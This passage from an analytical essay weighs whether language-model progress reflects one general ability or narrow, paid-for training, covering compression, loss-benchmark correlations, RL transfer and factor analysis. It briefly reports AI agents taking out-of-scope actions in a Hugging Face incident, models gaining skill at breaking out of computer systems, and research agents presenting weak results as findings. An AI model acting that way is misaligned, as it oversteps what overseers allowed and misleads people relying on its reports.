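Arithmetic coding gets very close to these minimums. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so under Model A "Cats" gets a slice 0.02 wide. It divides that slice among the possible second tokens, keeps the part that belongs to "chase", and does the same for "mice". The final slice is 0.001 wide. Any number inside it identifies the sentence, and writing one down takes roughly ten binary digits. The decoder runs the same model, makes the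 same divisions and reads off the tokens in order. Greene notes that for long texts the code is within a couple of bits of the theoretical minimum.

Conversely, a compressor that stores a text in L bits has in effect given it a probability of about 2^−L. Pretraining loss is the average surprisal per token, in natural logarithms instead of base 2, so lowering the loss also makes the model a better compressor. Strictly, the decoder also needs the model, whose parameters take up many billions of bits. That overhead becomes negligible when the model compresses enough text, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*.

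### From compression to skills

Prediction and compression are mathematically equivalent, but the claim that either one produces intelligence needs a further argument, which depends on the model being small relative to its data. The essay *The Slogan Strikes Again* observes that a large enough model could memorise its whole training text and reach a perfect loss. Current models are too small for that, so they have to learn more compact procedures instead. For example, storing a million sums takes a lot of room, while a procedure for addition takes very little and also works on sums not in the text.

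Web text is varied enough that many such procedures improve prediction. The next token might be part of a proof, a chess move, the dose in a medical note or an angry customer's reply. A model that has learned some mathematics, chess, medicine and psychology will predict these better than one that has learned only which words tend to occur together. Some of what a model learns also helps with several kinds of text. Learning to keep track of who has what, for example, improves its predictions in novels, contracts and computer programs. Pachocki told Nature that pretraining builds a "world model", which The Decoder describes as a kind of internal map of reality.

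The compression argument doesn't establish how much the skills overlap, which is the central question. A model could also lower its loss by learning thousands of unrelated tricks, each useful for one kind of text. Scores would then rise together without any shared ability causing the gains.

### Abilities that nobody planned

The best evidence for Pachocki's view is that models have acquired abilities their developers did not train them for. He points to in-context learning in GPT-3, useful chains of reasoning in GPT-4, and recent advances in mathematics and cybersecurity, which he links to lower loss.

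In-context learning means picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to the model's parameters. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) gives the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", which a language model completes with 12. Ordinary addition would give 11, so the model has to infer from the two examples that it should add one to the sum. Although the paper does not regard such models as generally intelligent, it says they indisputably have this ability. Next-token prediction could plausibly explain it, because web pages are full of lists, glossaries and worksheets in which the earlier entries set a pattern, and a model that can work out the pattern predicts the later entries better.

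GPT-3 is unusually clear evidence of what pretraining alone can produce, because it had no post-training at release. But what it could do doesn't establish a single general ability, because it could have learned translation from bilingual pages and arithmetic from worksheets, with nothing in common between the two. In-context learning is harder to explain as a set of separately learned skills, since it works on patterns from many subjects, including patterns the model has probably never seen.

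GPT-4's chains of reasoning mattered for later RL training. RL has nothing to reinforce if every attempt fails, so the base model has to produce a useful chain at least occasionally before RL can make such chains common. Pachocki likewise describes the training of reasoning models as unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought.

The recent advances are weaker evidence for pretraining. Pachocki writes that models are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems, and lower loss may well have contributed. But mathematics and programming suit RL best, so heavy training on those subjects would be expected to produce roughly these advances whether or not the base model had improved.

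### Which ability, and when?

Nobody has yet managed to predict from a frontier model's loss what it will be able to do, as one might hope to if loss measures the growth of one underlying ability. thezvi reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Kaplan says that researchers can use loss to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but a forecast of overall strength doesn't show which skills the model will have. For example, a developer might know how much better the next model will predict code without knowing whether it will be able to break into a bank's computers.

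Small models acquire skills in a more regular order than this suggests. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Neubig (2026) tracked performance on simple tasks during the pretraining of models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The tasks included looking up facts, changing the forms of words, working out what a pronoun refers to, logic, mathematics, and combinations of these. Neubig recorded when each model's accuracy on each task passed a fixed threshold. The order was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs of models. Models usually learned combined tasks after the component tasks.

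Neubig could also predict how accuracy on new combined tasks would change during training, without testing the models on them. The method compares the models' internal representations of different tasks, because accuracy tends to improve along similar paths on tasks with similar representations. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model.

This weakens the objection that abilities appear unpredictably, at least for simple tasks in small models. It is only modest support for a single ability, because skills learned in a fixed order can still be different skills, as counting and multiplying are. The method also requires access to the model's internals and a set of tasks chosen in advance, so nobody could have used it in 2020 to predict that chains of reasoning were coming.

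### Earlier studies of loss and ability

Long before OpenAI published its losses, researchers had used open models to check whether loss and ability are correlated. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) studied Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and share a tokenizer and training data. The researchers used saved copies of six models from different points in training to compare a small model late in its training with a large one that had reached the same perplexity much earlier.

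Models with the same perplexity made similar predictions, whatever their size. Perplexity was also a better predictor of how well they did on 74 multiple-choice tasks, with a few examples in the prompt, than the number of parameters or the amount of computation. As models grew, they gave higher probabilities to both the right and wrong options, but accuracy improved because the probabilities of the right options rose faster.

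Xia and colleagues also found that what a model had stopped improving on was mostly prepositions, punctuation and other tokens with little content. To find out what small models get wrong, they generated text to which the 125-million-parameter model assigned a much higher probability than the 30-billion-parameter one did. The text was grammatical but strange, such as "Fortunately, it wasn't all that great". So even the smallest model had learned a good deal of grammar, and further reductions in loss had to come mainly from other kinds of knowledge. This fits the argument that a predictor has to keep acquiring new skills to keep improving.

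Huang and colleagues measured how well 31 public models from many organisations compressed recent text that was unlikely to be in their training data. The text consisted of about 131 million characters of web pages, 98 million of program code and 101 million of mathematics papers. They used bits per character, which allows comparison between models with different tokenizers. They then compared the results with the models' scores on 12 benchmarks.

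| Area | Text to compress | Correlation with benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages | −0.935 |
| Programming | Code from GitHub | −0.937 |
| Mathematical reasoning | Mathematics papers | −0.953 |
| All three together | All three | −0.931 |

A correlation of −1 would put every model exactly on a straight line, with scores rising as the number of bits fell. The models came close, with average benchmark scores across the three areas typically differing from the line by about three percentage points.

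These striking results support a link between loss and ability more than they support one general ability. Huang and colleagues matched each type of benchmark with its own type of text, partly because a model that compresses one type well may not compress another well. Twelve of the 31 models specialised in code or mathematics, and the researchers tested those only in their own fields. A coding model with low loss on code and high scores on coding tests fits the line, but it may still be poor at history. The combined result, based on the other 19 models, shows that general-purpose models that compress more kinds of text well also do better overall, but those models had trained on all of those kinds.

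Both studies also used base models much weaker than today's, and Huang and colleagues left out the weakest models, whose results were too noisy. Benchmark scores can also mislead. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which training a model on extra multiple-choice data raised its scores on multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, by more than ten points but did not change its score on TriviaQA, an open-ended quiz.

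### Does lower loss cause the gains?

This strong correlation between loss and benchmark scores could have another explanation. A company with more computing power and better engineers will usually train a model with a lower loss. It will also tend to collect more good training data in mathematics and code, which raises benchmark scores directly. Loss and scores would then move together even if lowering the loss had no effect on the scores.

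Xia and colleagues come closer to ruling this out, because their models had the same data and similar training procedures. The models differed mainly in size and length of training, and neither mattered much among models with the same perplexity. But because the data never varied, the study can't show whether two models that reach the same loss from different data have the same abilities. That is the relevant comparison for commercial models, whose developers keep changing the data mix.

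Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that if a rule limited how low a model's loss could go, a company could deliberately make a very capable model score badly on perplexity, with a trick like Ivanov's missing letter Z. This is less of a problem for Pachocki's argument, which concerns developers who are trying to predict their data as well as possible.

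Loss can be a useful indicator of ability without causing it. Pachocki's argument requires only that the process that lowers loss also builds abilities, and that those abilities are much the same however the developer lowers the loss. Raschka finds it fascinating how well log-perplexity still tracks the performance that people perceive. An experiment could test the connection directly by training several models to the same loss on different mixtures of data, then comparing their skills on subjects that none of the mixtures emphasised.

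### Reasoning as a general skill

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in GPT-4.5, yet its products improved enormously. Someone who believes that one general ability is rising can say either that post-training drew out more of the ability models had already gained in pretraining, or that RL itself taught them something general.

The argument for the second explanation resembles the argument about compression. A reasoning model learns from thousands of tasks, and some habits help with nearly all of them, such as splitting a problem into parts, testing an answer against a simple case, and abandoning an approach that isn't working. A trick for one type of equation earns a reward only on that type, so RL should reinforce the general habits most often. A model that learned them on mathematics could then use them to plan an experiment or draft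 a contract.

Pachocki again gives the clearest support for this version, although he combines it with the first. In *An Alien Mind* he writes that a lot of a model's capability comes from its written reasoning. He dates his confidence in the method to mid-2023, when an OpenAI project called RLSlow produced its first convincing results. That night, he and a colleague absorbed the idea that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetimes, which suggests they expected the method to improve more than answers to a few kinds of puzzle. In an April 2026 interview, published as The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Pachocki discussed extending RL beyond fields where answers are easy to verify. He also discussed mathematics and physics benchmarks as proxies for general intelligence, which they can be only if the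 abilities behind the scores are useful elsewhere.

The word "unlocking", however, suggests that the ability was already in the base model. Pachocki also reports that, with better pretraining, OpenAI's models have become "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all". This is evidence that the ability comes from pretraining, but it isn't conclusive, because he gives no figures and the finished models had also been trained with RL.

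The habits may also transfer between subjects less well than they seem to. A model that has learned to check its work in arithmetic may still lack the medical knowledge to tell whether a diagnosis is right. Researchers can test for transfer by training a model on one subject and evaluating it on another.

Pachocki gives an example of uneven generalisation from alignment training, which aims to make models act on human values. In an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents respected a boundary against manipulating people but took other actions that were out of scope and against the spirit of what they had learned. The example is only suggestive, because good conduct is different from skill at reasoning. Pachocki also says that researchers have no satisfactory theory of generalisation and are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

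He also concedes that current algorithms generally improve easy-to-measure capabilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. If a single ability explained all the gains, it is not clear why ease of measurement should matter so much. OpenAI also believes it could make its models better at mathematics research in particular by focusing on it, but has prioritized automating AI research and alignment work. It would have little reason to choose between these fields if progress in one brought equal progress in all the others.

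## The view that recent gains are narrow and paid for task by task

If gains are narrow, it is easy to explain why OpenAI needs to choose between fields. People who hold this view agree that scores are rising almost everywhere, but they attribute the rise to many separate projects, each aimed at one kind of task. They expect models to do much worse on work that no project has covered.

### Finding a weak spot and training on it

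A project of this sort starts when a company notices that its model does a task badly, such as handling insurance claims. The company writes a test to measure the model's performance, produces training material about claims, trains the model on it and runs the test again. If the score is still too low, the company makes more material.

Models now write much of that material themselves. In *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, Leandro von Werra, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, explains how developers keep such synthetic data from being repetitive or wrong. Without source material, a model's output tends to be repetitive. In von Werra's quick test, three of the four short stories Claude wrote about historic events were about the Lighthouse of Alexandria. If the developer supplies a Wikipedia article with each request, the stories vary and the model uses the facts accurately.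 When a task's results can be verified, the developer can also discard the failures. For example, a model writes fixes for software bugs, and only those that pass the project's own tests go into the training data.

Some skills need practice as well as examples. To teach a model to use a web browser, developers build simulated environments where it can repeat a narrow set of tasks and earn rewards. Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls these environments "RL gyms" in the letter *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* and says building them takes even more work than preparing data.

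### How a score can rise without leaked answers

The crudest way to raise a benchmark score is to train on the answers. Even if a developer avoids that, the score can overstate the model's ability, because the model can overfit to the type and format of the questions. Von Werra thinks this overfitting is why some models do very well on benchmarks and then disappoint the people who try them.

Suppose a benchmark consists of bug reports from Python projects, each with tests that a correct fix must pass. A developer trains a model on 50,000 other bug reports in the same form. None of them are in the benchmark, so a search for leaked questions finds nothing. The model learns to fix bugs, but it also learns that every report describes a real bug, that the fix usually takes a few lines, and that somebody has written tests. These assumptions may not hold when a colleague says that a page feels slow.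 The model's benchmark score therefore rises more than its usefulness in an office.

The multiple-choice experiment that Huang and colleagues cite shows the effect on a small scale, because the gains did not carry over to an open-ended quiz. Something similar probably happens at large companies. In a comment on Dean Valentine's *Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit* (2025), a Google DeepMind employee wrote that the company had several defences against leaks but did "hill climb on notable benchmarks", meaning that it makes changes and keeps the ones that raise the score. The employee thought some overfitting was likely, and not only at Google DeepMind. The employee added that benchmarks had once predicted usefulness reasonably well but mostly no longer did, though tests of agents were probably an exception.

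### A complaint from early 2025

Valentine's post was a complaint about the gap between scores and usefulness. Romero (2025), in *Even Optimists Say Recent AI Progress Feels Mostly Like Bullshit*, suggests that it was more persuasive because it came from an optimist. Valentine had co-founded a start-up that used language models to search large codebases for security flaws. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in 2024, switching to it from GPT-4o almost immediately raised the company's internal test scores toward their maximum. Claude 3.6 brought a small further gain and 3.7 a smaller one. No other release made a significant difference, including OpenAI's first reasoning models, although published scores kept climbing. Founders of other AI start-ups told Valentine they had seen the same pattern.

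Valentine's models had to find their way around a real codebase, infer what the application needed to protect, and see where the protection failed, whereas public security tests of the time used isolated pieces of code or small applications with an explicit challenge. The post is therefore decent evidence of a narrow gain, but it concerns one product. Valentine also suspected that the models' behaviour was part of the trouble. They kept listing theoretical flaws when told to report only those an attacker could exploit, perhaps because their training had taught them to sound clever in conversation. A commenter in the same line of work had seen the same pattern and could not tell whether the reasoning models lacked the ability or needed different prompts.

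Another commenter pointed to Kagi, a search company that keeps its test questions private. GPT-4.5 had scored 69% on them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 44%, so leaked answers were unlikely to explain all the progress in those months. But Kagi's questions were short and self-contained, like those in the public benchmarks.

Later developments have made the complaint outdated. Willison's invisible line in coding came at the end of 2025, and in March 2026 the Princeton researcher Peter Kirgis wrote in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* that recent advances had dramatically changed the timeline for AI's major effects on society, despite persistent limitations. Pachocki also reports skill at breaking into computer systems, which is close to what Valentine needed. Developers may have achieved that by training heavily on security, so the improvement is compatible with either broad or narrow gains.

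Another sceptic that spring, Thane Ruthenis, doubted in *A Bear Case* that ever longer chains of reasoning would solve mathematics, but conceded that if they did, the other predictions might fail too. Mathematics has since become one of the fields in which AI has advanced fastest. A sceptic today has to explain why the same progress would not follow in other fields.

### Uneven data, uneven ability

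Von Werra argues that progress follows the supply of data. Early chatbots were good at recipes, gift ideas and news summaries, which are plentiful on the web, and bad at programming and mathematics, where good examples were sparse. Models improved at both when developers looked for better examples.

Programming had the most training data available. Von Werra counts 28 million public code repositories, with more than a billion recorded changes and 500 million accepted proposals for changes each year. These records include mistakes, discussion and fixes as well as the finished programs. Mathematics had less data, so developers searched the web again for university exercises and added synthetic problems. The developers of Qwen2.5-Math, a Chinese model, collected up to a trillion tokens this way.

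Training material for experimental science is harder to supply. Published papers report results, but the failed experiments and the arguments about what to try next seldom reach the web. Checking a claim about a chemical may also require a laboratory, whereas a program can check a proof. Von Werra expected science to remain a weak area until somebody records the process or simulates it.

This account fits the order in which the abilities arrived, but that order is weaker evidence that data was the cause. Programming is also easy to check and profitable to automate, and any of these advantages could have put it first. The account is also hard to refute, since its defenders can attribute every success to data the developer had and every failure to data it lacked. Von Werra goes too far in seeing "no notable signs of generalization", because the same essay describes GPT-3 learning somewhat novel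 tasks in context, which is a form of generalisation.

Ng's version is milder and probably closer to the truth. Language models are much more general than earlier software that predicted house prices or played chess, but much less general than people. Ng writes that a model trained on the public web still struggled to use simple websites reliably or to write in styles that many editors could imitate. A person reads a tiny fraction of that text and practises far less, yet copes with a wider range of tasks. Models have since improved at using computers, but Ng's point is about how much training that took. A model that generalised as people do would have needed to train on only a few websites.

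### What each percentage point costs

In the contingent world, skills don't transfer between tasks, so Burnham infers that developers must pay for every point. Suppose a company wants its model to do 1,000 kinds of office task, and a practice environment for each one costs $100,000. Without transfer, the total cost is $100 million. If each environment also teaches nine neighbouring tasks, the company needs only 100 environments, which cost $10 million. In the deep world, a handful of environments might be enough.

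Jobs also combine tasks. A thousand skills make 499,500 pairs, and a company that had to train every pair separately would spend about $50 billion before training any combinations of three. If a model can combine skills it learned separately, its developer avoids nearly all of that cost. The cost of general competence therefore depends more on how well models combine skills than on how many skills there are.

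Steve Newman of the Golden Gate Institute for AI asks how far developers can get by "simply putting an insane number of things in distribution". A task is in distribution when it resembles those the model trained on. Burnham, writing for Epoch AI, quotes this as one of the trillion-dollar questions and doubts that there is any limit in principle, which would make money the main constraint.

An ability may cost less to add once one model has it, because other developers can train their own models on that model's output, a practice called distillation. Von Werra's example is DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model whose ability came from a complex RL process. DeepSeek then transferred much of that ability to smaller models just by fine-tuning them on text R1 had written. Companies also distill internally from large models that they never release because they would cost too much to run. Even with distillation,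 a developer still has to produce each ability the first time.

### Work that no program can mark

Money alone may not be enough to give models practice at work that can't be scored automatically. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they object to forecasts that extend the results on verifiable tasks to everything else.

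Their main evidence is an experiment that Kirgis, Kapoor, Newman and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for computing to write its own paper on each question. Those researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. The agents could not look up the unpublished findings, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

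The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions similar to the original authors', tested them on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand, and presented the weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with hours left and more than half of their model budget unspent.

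For the question of breadth, the most interesting result is how the agents handled criticism. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never received an acceptance. The reviews raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats and keeping the same design. Evidently, a model can recognise a bad experiment and still not abandon it. On the narrow view, this is because developers have trained models much more to recognise bad experiments than to abandon them.

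But a single general ability could still produce a gap between engineering and research if research is simply harder. The formula behind the ECI predicts the same pattern for an easy benchmark and a hard one. Kirgis and colleagues also did not give human researchers new to the topic the same six days, so it is unclear how unusual the failure was. The sample was two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. However, a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software produced nearly all the same failures, so a quirk of one model or its harness is a less likely explanation. Stronger models have come out since then.

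The claim that the chasm is "growing" requires a different kind of evidence, namely results from the same open-ended tests on successive models. Kapoor and colleagues plan to run such tests.

### Why a believer in reinforcement learning changed his mind

Jerry Tworek helped build o1 and o3 at OpenAI, where he was known as a reinforcement learning (RL) maximalist. He thought large-scale RL was the last thing needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as versatile as a person, and in 2024 he thought AGI might arrive in 2025. He has since changed his mind, for reasons given in 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese report on an interview with him and Rohan Anil, his co-founder at the AI company Core Automation.

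According to Tworek, researchers decide which ability they want, build training tasks for it, and test the model on similar tasks, so the scores are bound to rise. Users bring vaguer problems, in combinations that nobody anticipated. Researchers may run out of training problems hard enough to challenge the model long before they have covered what users will ask. When the model fails at something new, people at the laboratory collect examples and retrain it. On this account, the model depends on them to learn new things, because its parameters stay nearly fixed after release.

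A model can learn from its prompt, but only as much as the prompt holds, and it loses what it learned when the session ends or the software condenses the text. Developers can instead keep fine-tuning the model on new experience, but that takes a lot of data and can damage what the model already knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In Tworek's view, more RL would not obviously help, because it is only one way of learning from experience, similar to practising a kick until the ball goes where you want. People learn mathematics differently, by reading definitions, comparing concepts and working things through in their heads, often with no reward to guide them.

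In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*, Tworek says that when a model fails at a problem, "you get kind of hopeless pretty quickly", because it has no good way to update its knowledge from the failure. The behavior of the agents that kept adding caveats to a failed design largely fits this description.

According to 许, in *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年*, he still regards large-scale RL as a necessary step, sees the transformer (the network design behind nearly all current language models) as the bottleneck, and expects AI to carry out the whole cycle of AI research in about two years. Earlier in 2026, The Decoder reported, he thought AGI was possible by 2029, mainly through continuous learning. Ilya Sutskever told OpenAI's staff in 2019 that the path to AGI was a huge generative model followed by RL. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November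 2025 interview* (2025) gives his later view that an age of scaling ran from 2020 to 2025 and that another age of research begins in 2026.

Tworek has a commercial interest in the diagnosis because his company is trying to build models that keep learning. He also had an unusually close view of what RL did for o1 and o3. His argument is partly separate from the question of transfer, because a model whose training transferred well to new subjects would still depend on its developer if it could not remember what it learned on the job.

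### Can narrow training produce breadth?

Burnham considers developers' spending on specialised data stronger evidence of weak transfer than anything in the benchmark scores, but points out that companies could be buying RL environments for particular industries even if RL generalises very well. A bank that wants a model for loan applications cares about the last few points of accuracy, and training on loan applications may be the cheapest way to get them, even if the model has learned a lot from other work. A wide variety of environments could also be what teaches models general habits, in which case a developer who believed in transfer would buy more of them.

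The size of the purchases therefore can't show whether the gains are narrow. A better test would be whether the thousandth environment takes less training to master than the tenth, since transfer should give the model a head start. Burnham suggests testing models on something unusual and seeing whether the results follow their general scores. But outsiders can't see a model's training data, so they don't know what is unusual for it, and the tests that the best models do badly on tend to attract the most attention.

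Another reply is that gains are narrow but that this matters little. A customer whose work resembles what the model was trained on has no reason to care how it performs on other tasks, and developers can keep widening the range of tasks they train on. Ng calls this process piecemeal but still expects it to bring rapid progress, helped somewhat by the limited generalisation that models do show. The reply is strongest for common tasks that change slowly, and weaker for jobs whose tasks change faster than developers can build training environments for them.

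The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes this reply furthest in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits them at work, and he considers it naive to think a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar jobs. He nevertheless expects superintelligence by 2030, because AI that is good at AI research could help build systems without those weaknesses. On this argument, developers need to automate only AI research, the field they know best. That field includes plenty of verifiable work, such as making training code faster, but it also requires the judgement to drop a failing idea, which the agents in the NeurIPS experiment lacked.

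## Do benchmark scores reflect one ability or several?

Models that do well on mathematics benchmarks tend to do well on programming and reasoning benchmarks too, which Epoch AI takes as a sign of a common factor. Published scores rarely show a model that is good at AI research but mediocre at everything else, which could easily happen if developers invested in each skill separately. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on others, and he proposed a single general intelligence to explain it. Researchers now apply the statistical methods that grew out of his work to AI models.

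### Correlations between benchmarks

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 when the scores lie on a rising line, −1 when they lie on a falling line, and 0 when a straight line doesn't help predict one from the other. A rank correlation uses each model's rank instead of its score, so it is 1 whenever the models are in the same order on both benchmarks. A correlation matrix is a table with a row and a column for every benchmark, and each cell holds the correlation between two of them.

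Epoch AI computed rank correlations among 15 benchmarks, using only pairs with at least five models in common. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a maths test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

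Some of this agreement comes from the wide range of models tested. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Rankings could differ more on a benchmark that covers only recent models.

The category names may also exaggerate how different the benchmarks are. Many benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning that they do a poor job of measuring the ability they are supposed to measure. The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers who rate tasks by the abilities they require, checked 14 benchmarks. The abilities that a benchmark claimed to measure overlapped with those it did measure by at most 40%, and nine benchmarks had no overlap. If a coding test and a maths test both mainly require careful reading and logic, their scores will correlate even if skill at one doesn't help with the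 other.

### From many correlations to one component

Fifteen benchmarks have 105 correlations between them, too many to interpret one by one. Principal component analysis (PCA) condenses them in three steps:

1. Put every benchmark on the same scale, by subtracting its average score and dividing by its standard deviation. Each benchmark then has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1.
2. Find the weighted sum of the benchmarks that spreads the models out as widely as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This is the first component, and its variance is an eigenvalue.
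3. Find the weighted sum with the widest spread among those uncorrelated with the first component, and continue until there are as many components as benchmarks.

The eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks, so dividing an eigenvalue by that number gives the share of the variance that its component captures. Three invented cases, each with a maths, a coding and a writing test, show what to look for.

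| Correlations | Eigenvalues | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for every pair | 2.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 80% |
| 0.9 for maths and coding, 0 for the other pairs | 1.9, 1.0, 0.1 | 63% |
| 0 for every pair | 1, 1, 1 | 33% |

When writing scores are uncorrelated with maths and coding scores, they form a separate component. In the bottom row, the first component explains a third of the variance even though none of the tests are correlated, so a share that large in a small set of tests is not evidence of a common ability.

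If every pair among K benchmarks has the same correlation r, the share has a simple formula:

share of the first component = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

With many benchmarks, this is close to r. A large first component is mostly another way of saying that the correlations are high on average, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence.

Researchers use parallel analysis to decide how many components to keep. Even random numbers correlate a little by chance, so their first eigenvalue is above 1. To account for this, researchers generate hundreds of tables of random numbers, each the same size as the real table of models and benchmarks, and calculate the eigenvalues of each. They keep a real component if its eigenvalue is larger than 95% of the random eigenvalues of the same rank.

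Many studies use factor analysis, which is similar to PCA but is meant to separate what the tests share from what is specific to each test. Its percentages often refer only to the shared part, so they are hard to compare with those from PCA.

### One large component and a weak second one

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applied these methods to a public leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests all the models under the same conditions. The analysis covered 96 model configurations (each a model at one effort setting) with scores on all 12 benchmarks. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, or 79.4% of the variance, far above the threshold of 1.79 set by random data. The second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. The average rank correlation was 0.79, and from this the formula predicts that the first component's share would be 81%, so the PCA added little to the correlations.

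Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, similarly found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks. Every benchmark's loading on that factor (roughly, its correlation with it) was above 0.76. They then gave ten models adapted versions of three tests that psychologists use on people. The models' combined results on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks. But results on one of the tests, a picture version of Raven's matrices in which the solver completes a visual pattern, correlated at only 0.09. The sample is tiny, but the result illustrates that a general factor covers only the abilities its benchmarks test.

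In Burnham's analysis for Epoch AI of the data behind the ECI, the first component explained only about half the variance. The benchmarks were more varied, and many scores were missing, so Burnham estimated them from those of similar models. A second component was on the borderline of significance. It had positive weights for tests of office work, computer use and the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights for video, visual physics and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics. Burnham first described it as good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps maths. A colleague said, "it's Claude". The five models with the highest scores on this component were all Anthropic's, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's.

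Burnham calls this dimension "Claudiness" and takes it as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had worked hard on agentic coding, but this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced maths. In a purely deep world, models would differ only in general ability and noise, so a company's priorities could not produce such a dimension. However, the dimension is only borderline significant, which makes it weak evidence, and all the models at its extremes came out in 2024 or 2025.

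### When the second dimension is small but useful

Four of the benchmarks Zhu analysed imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps and tools. Zhu tested in two ways whether these economic benchmarks measure something that academic tests miss, and the results conflicted.

Under the rules set in advance, the structural test found no factor specific to the economic benchmarks. The predictive test estimated each benchmark's scores using only the other eleven. An average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the economic scores, while three factors explained 81%. The gain was small, but its confidence interval excluded zero. The three factors also predicted most of the academic benchmarks better than the average did, so the extra information was not specific to the economic benchmarks.

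These results are compatible because a real second dimension can be too small for parallel analysis to accept and still improve predictions. Parallel analysis accepts another factor only if it is bigger than chance could produce in a sample of 96, whereas the predictive test can detect an improvement of a few per cent. The evidence for a second dimension isn't secure, since the predictive advantage reversed with predictors based on decision trees, though these fitted the economic scores less well. Whenever Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three stayed in the data. Hiding all four at once would better test whether academic scores can substitute for tests of paid work.

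### Why earlier studies found one factor, three or five

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed models from the GPT-3 era and concluded that their capabilities "are not monolithic". It found three factors, which it called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found a general factor in open models, plus a smaller one for knowledge and reading. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) kept five factors in a much larger sample.

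| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | 3 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 | 5 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 1 general, 1 smaller |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 0.79 | 1 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the number of models. With thousands of models, chance correlations almost vanish, so parallel analysis retains factors that it would discard in a sample of 96. The rule for counting factors also matters. Zhu cites a study that used a looser rule and found eight factors among 60 models.

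The factors that can appear also depend on which tests are included. Burnell and colleagues included tests of next-word prediction, which formed the language-modelling factor. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions tended to do worse on that factor and better on reasoning, which helped separate the two. Later benchmark collections seldom include next-word prediction, and without it this factor can't appear. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) covers a single domain, cybersecurity, with 23 tasks and ten models, and its first component accounts for 95% of the variance.

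The ADeLe Team points out a more basic limit of factor analysis, which can find only abilities on which the models in the sample differ. If every model can spell and none can tell a good joke, neither ability will show up as a factor. The population of models also changes every few months, so an ability that once separated strong models from weak ones may disappear from the analysis because all the new models have it.

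Their own method avoids this by choosing 18 abilities in advance, including attention, reasoning and knowledge of several sciences. They rate how much of each ability a task demands, then estimate what level of demand a model can handle. An ability that every model lacks still appears, as a low score for all of them. But the 18 abilities come from the researchers' theory of intelligence, and the scores alone can't show that they are the right ones.

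### What a second number adds

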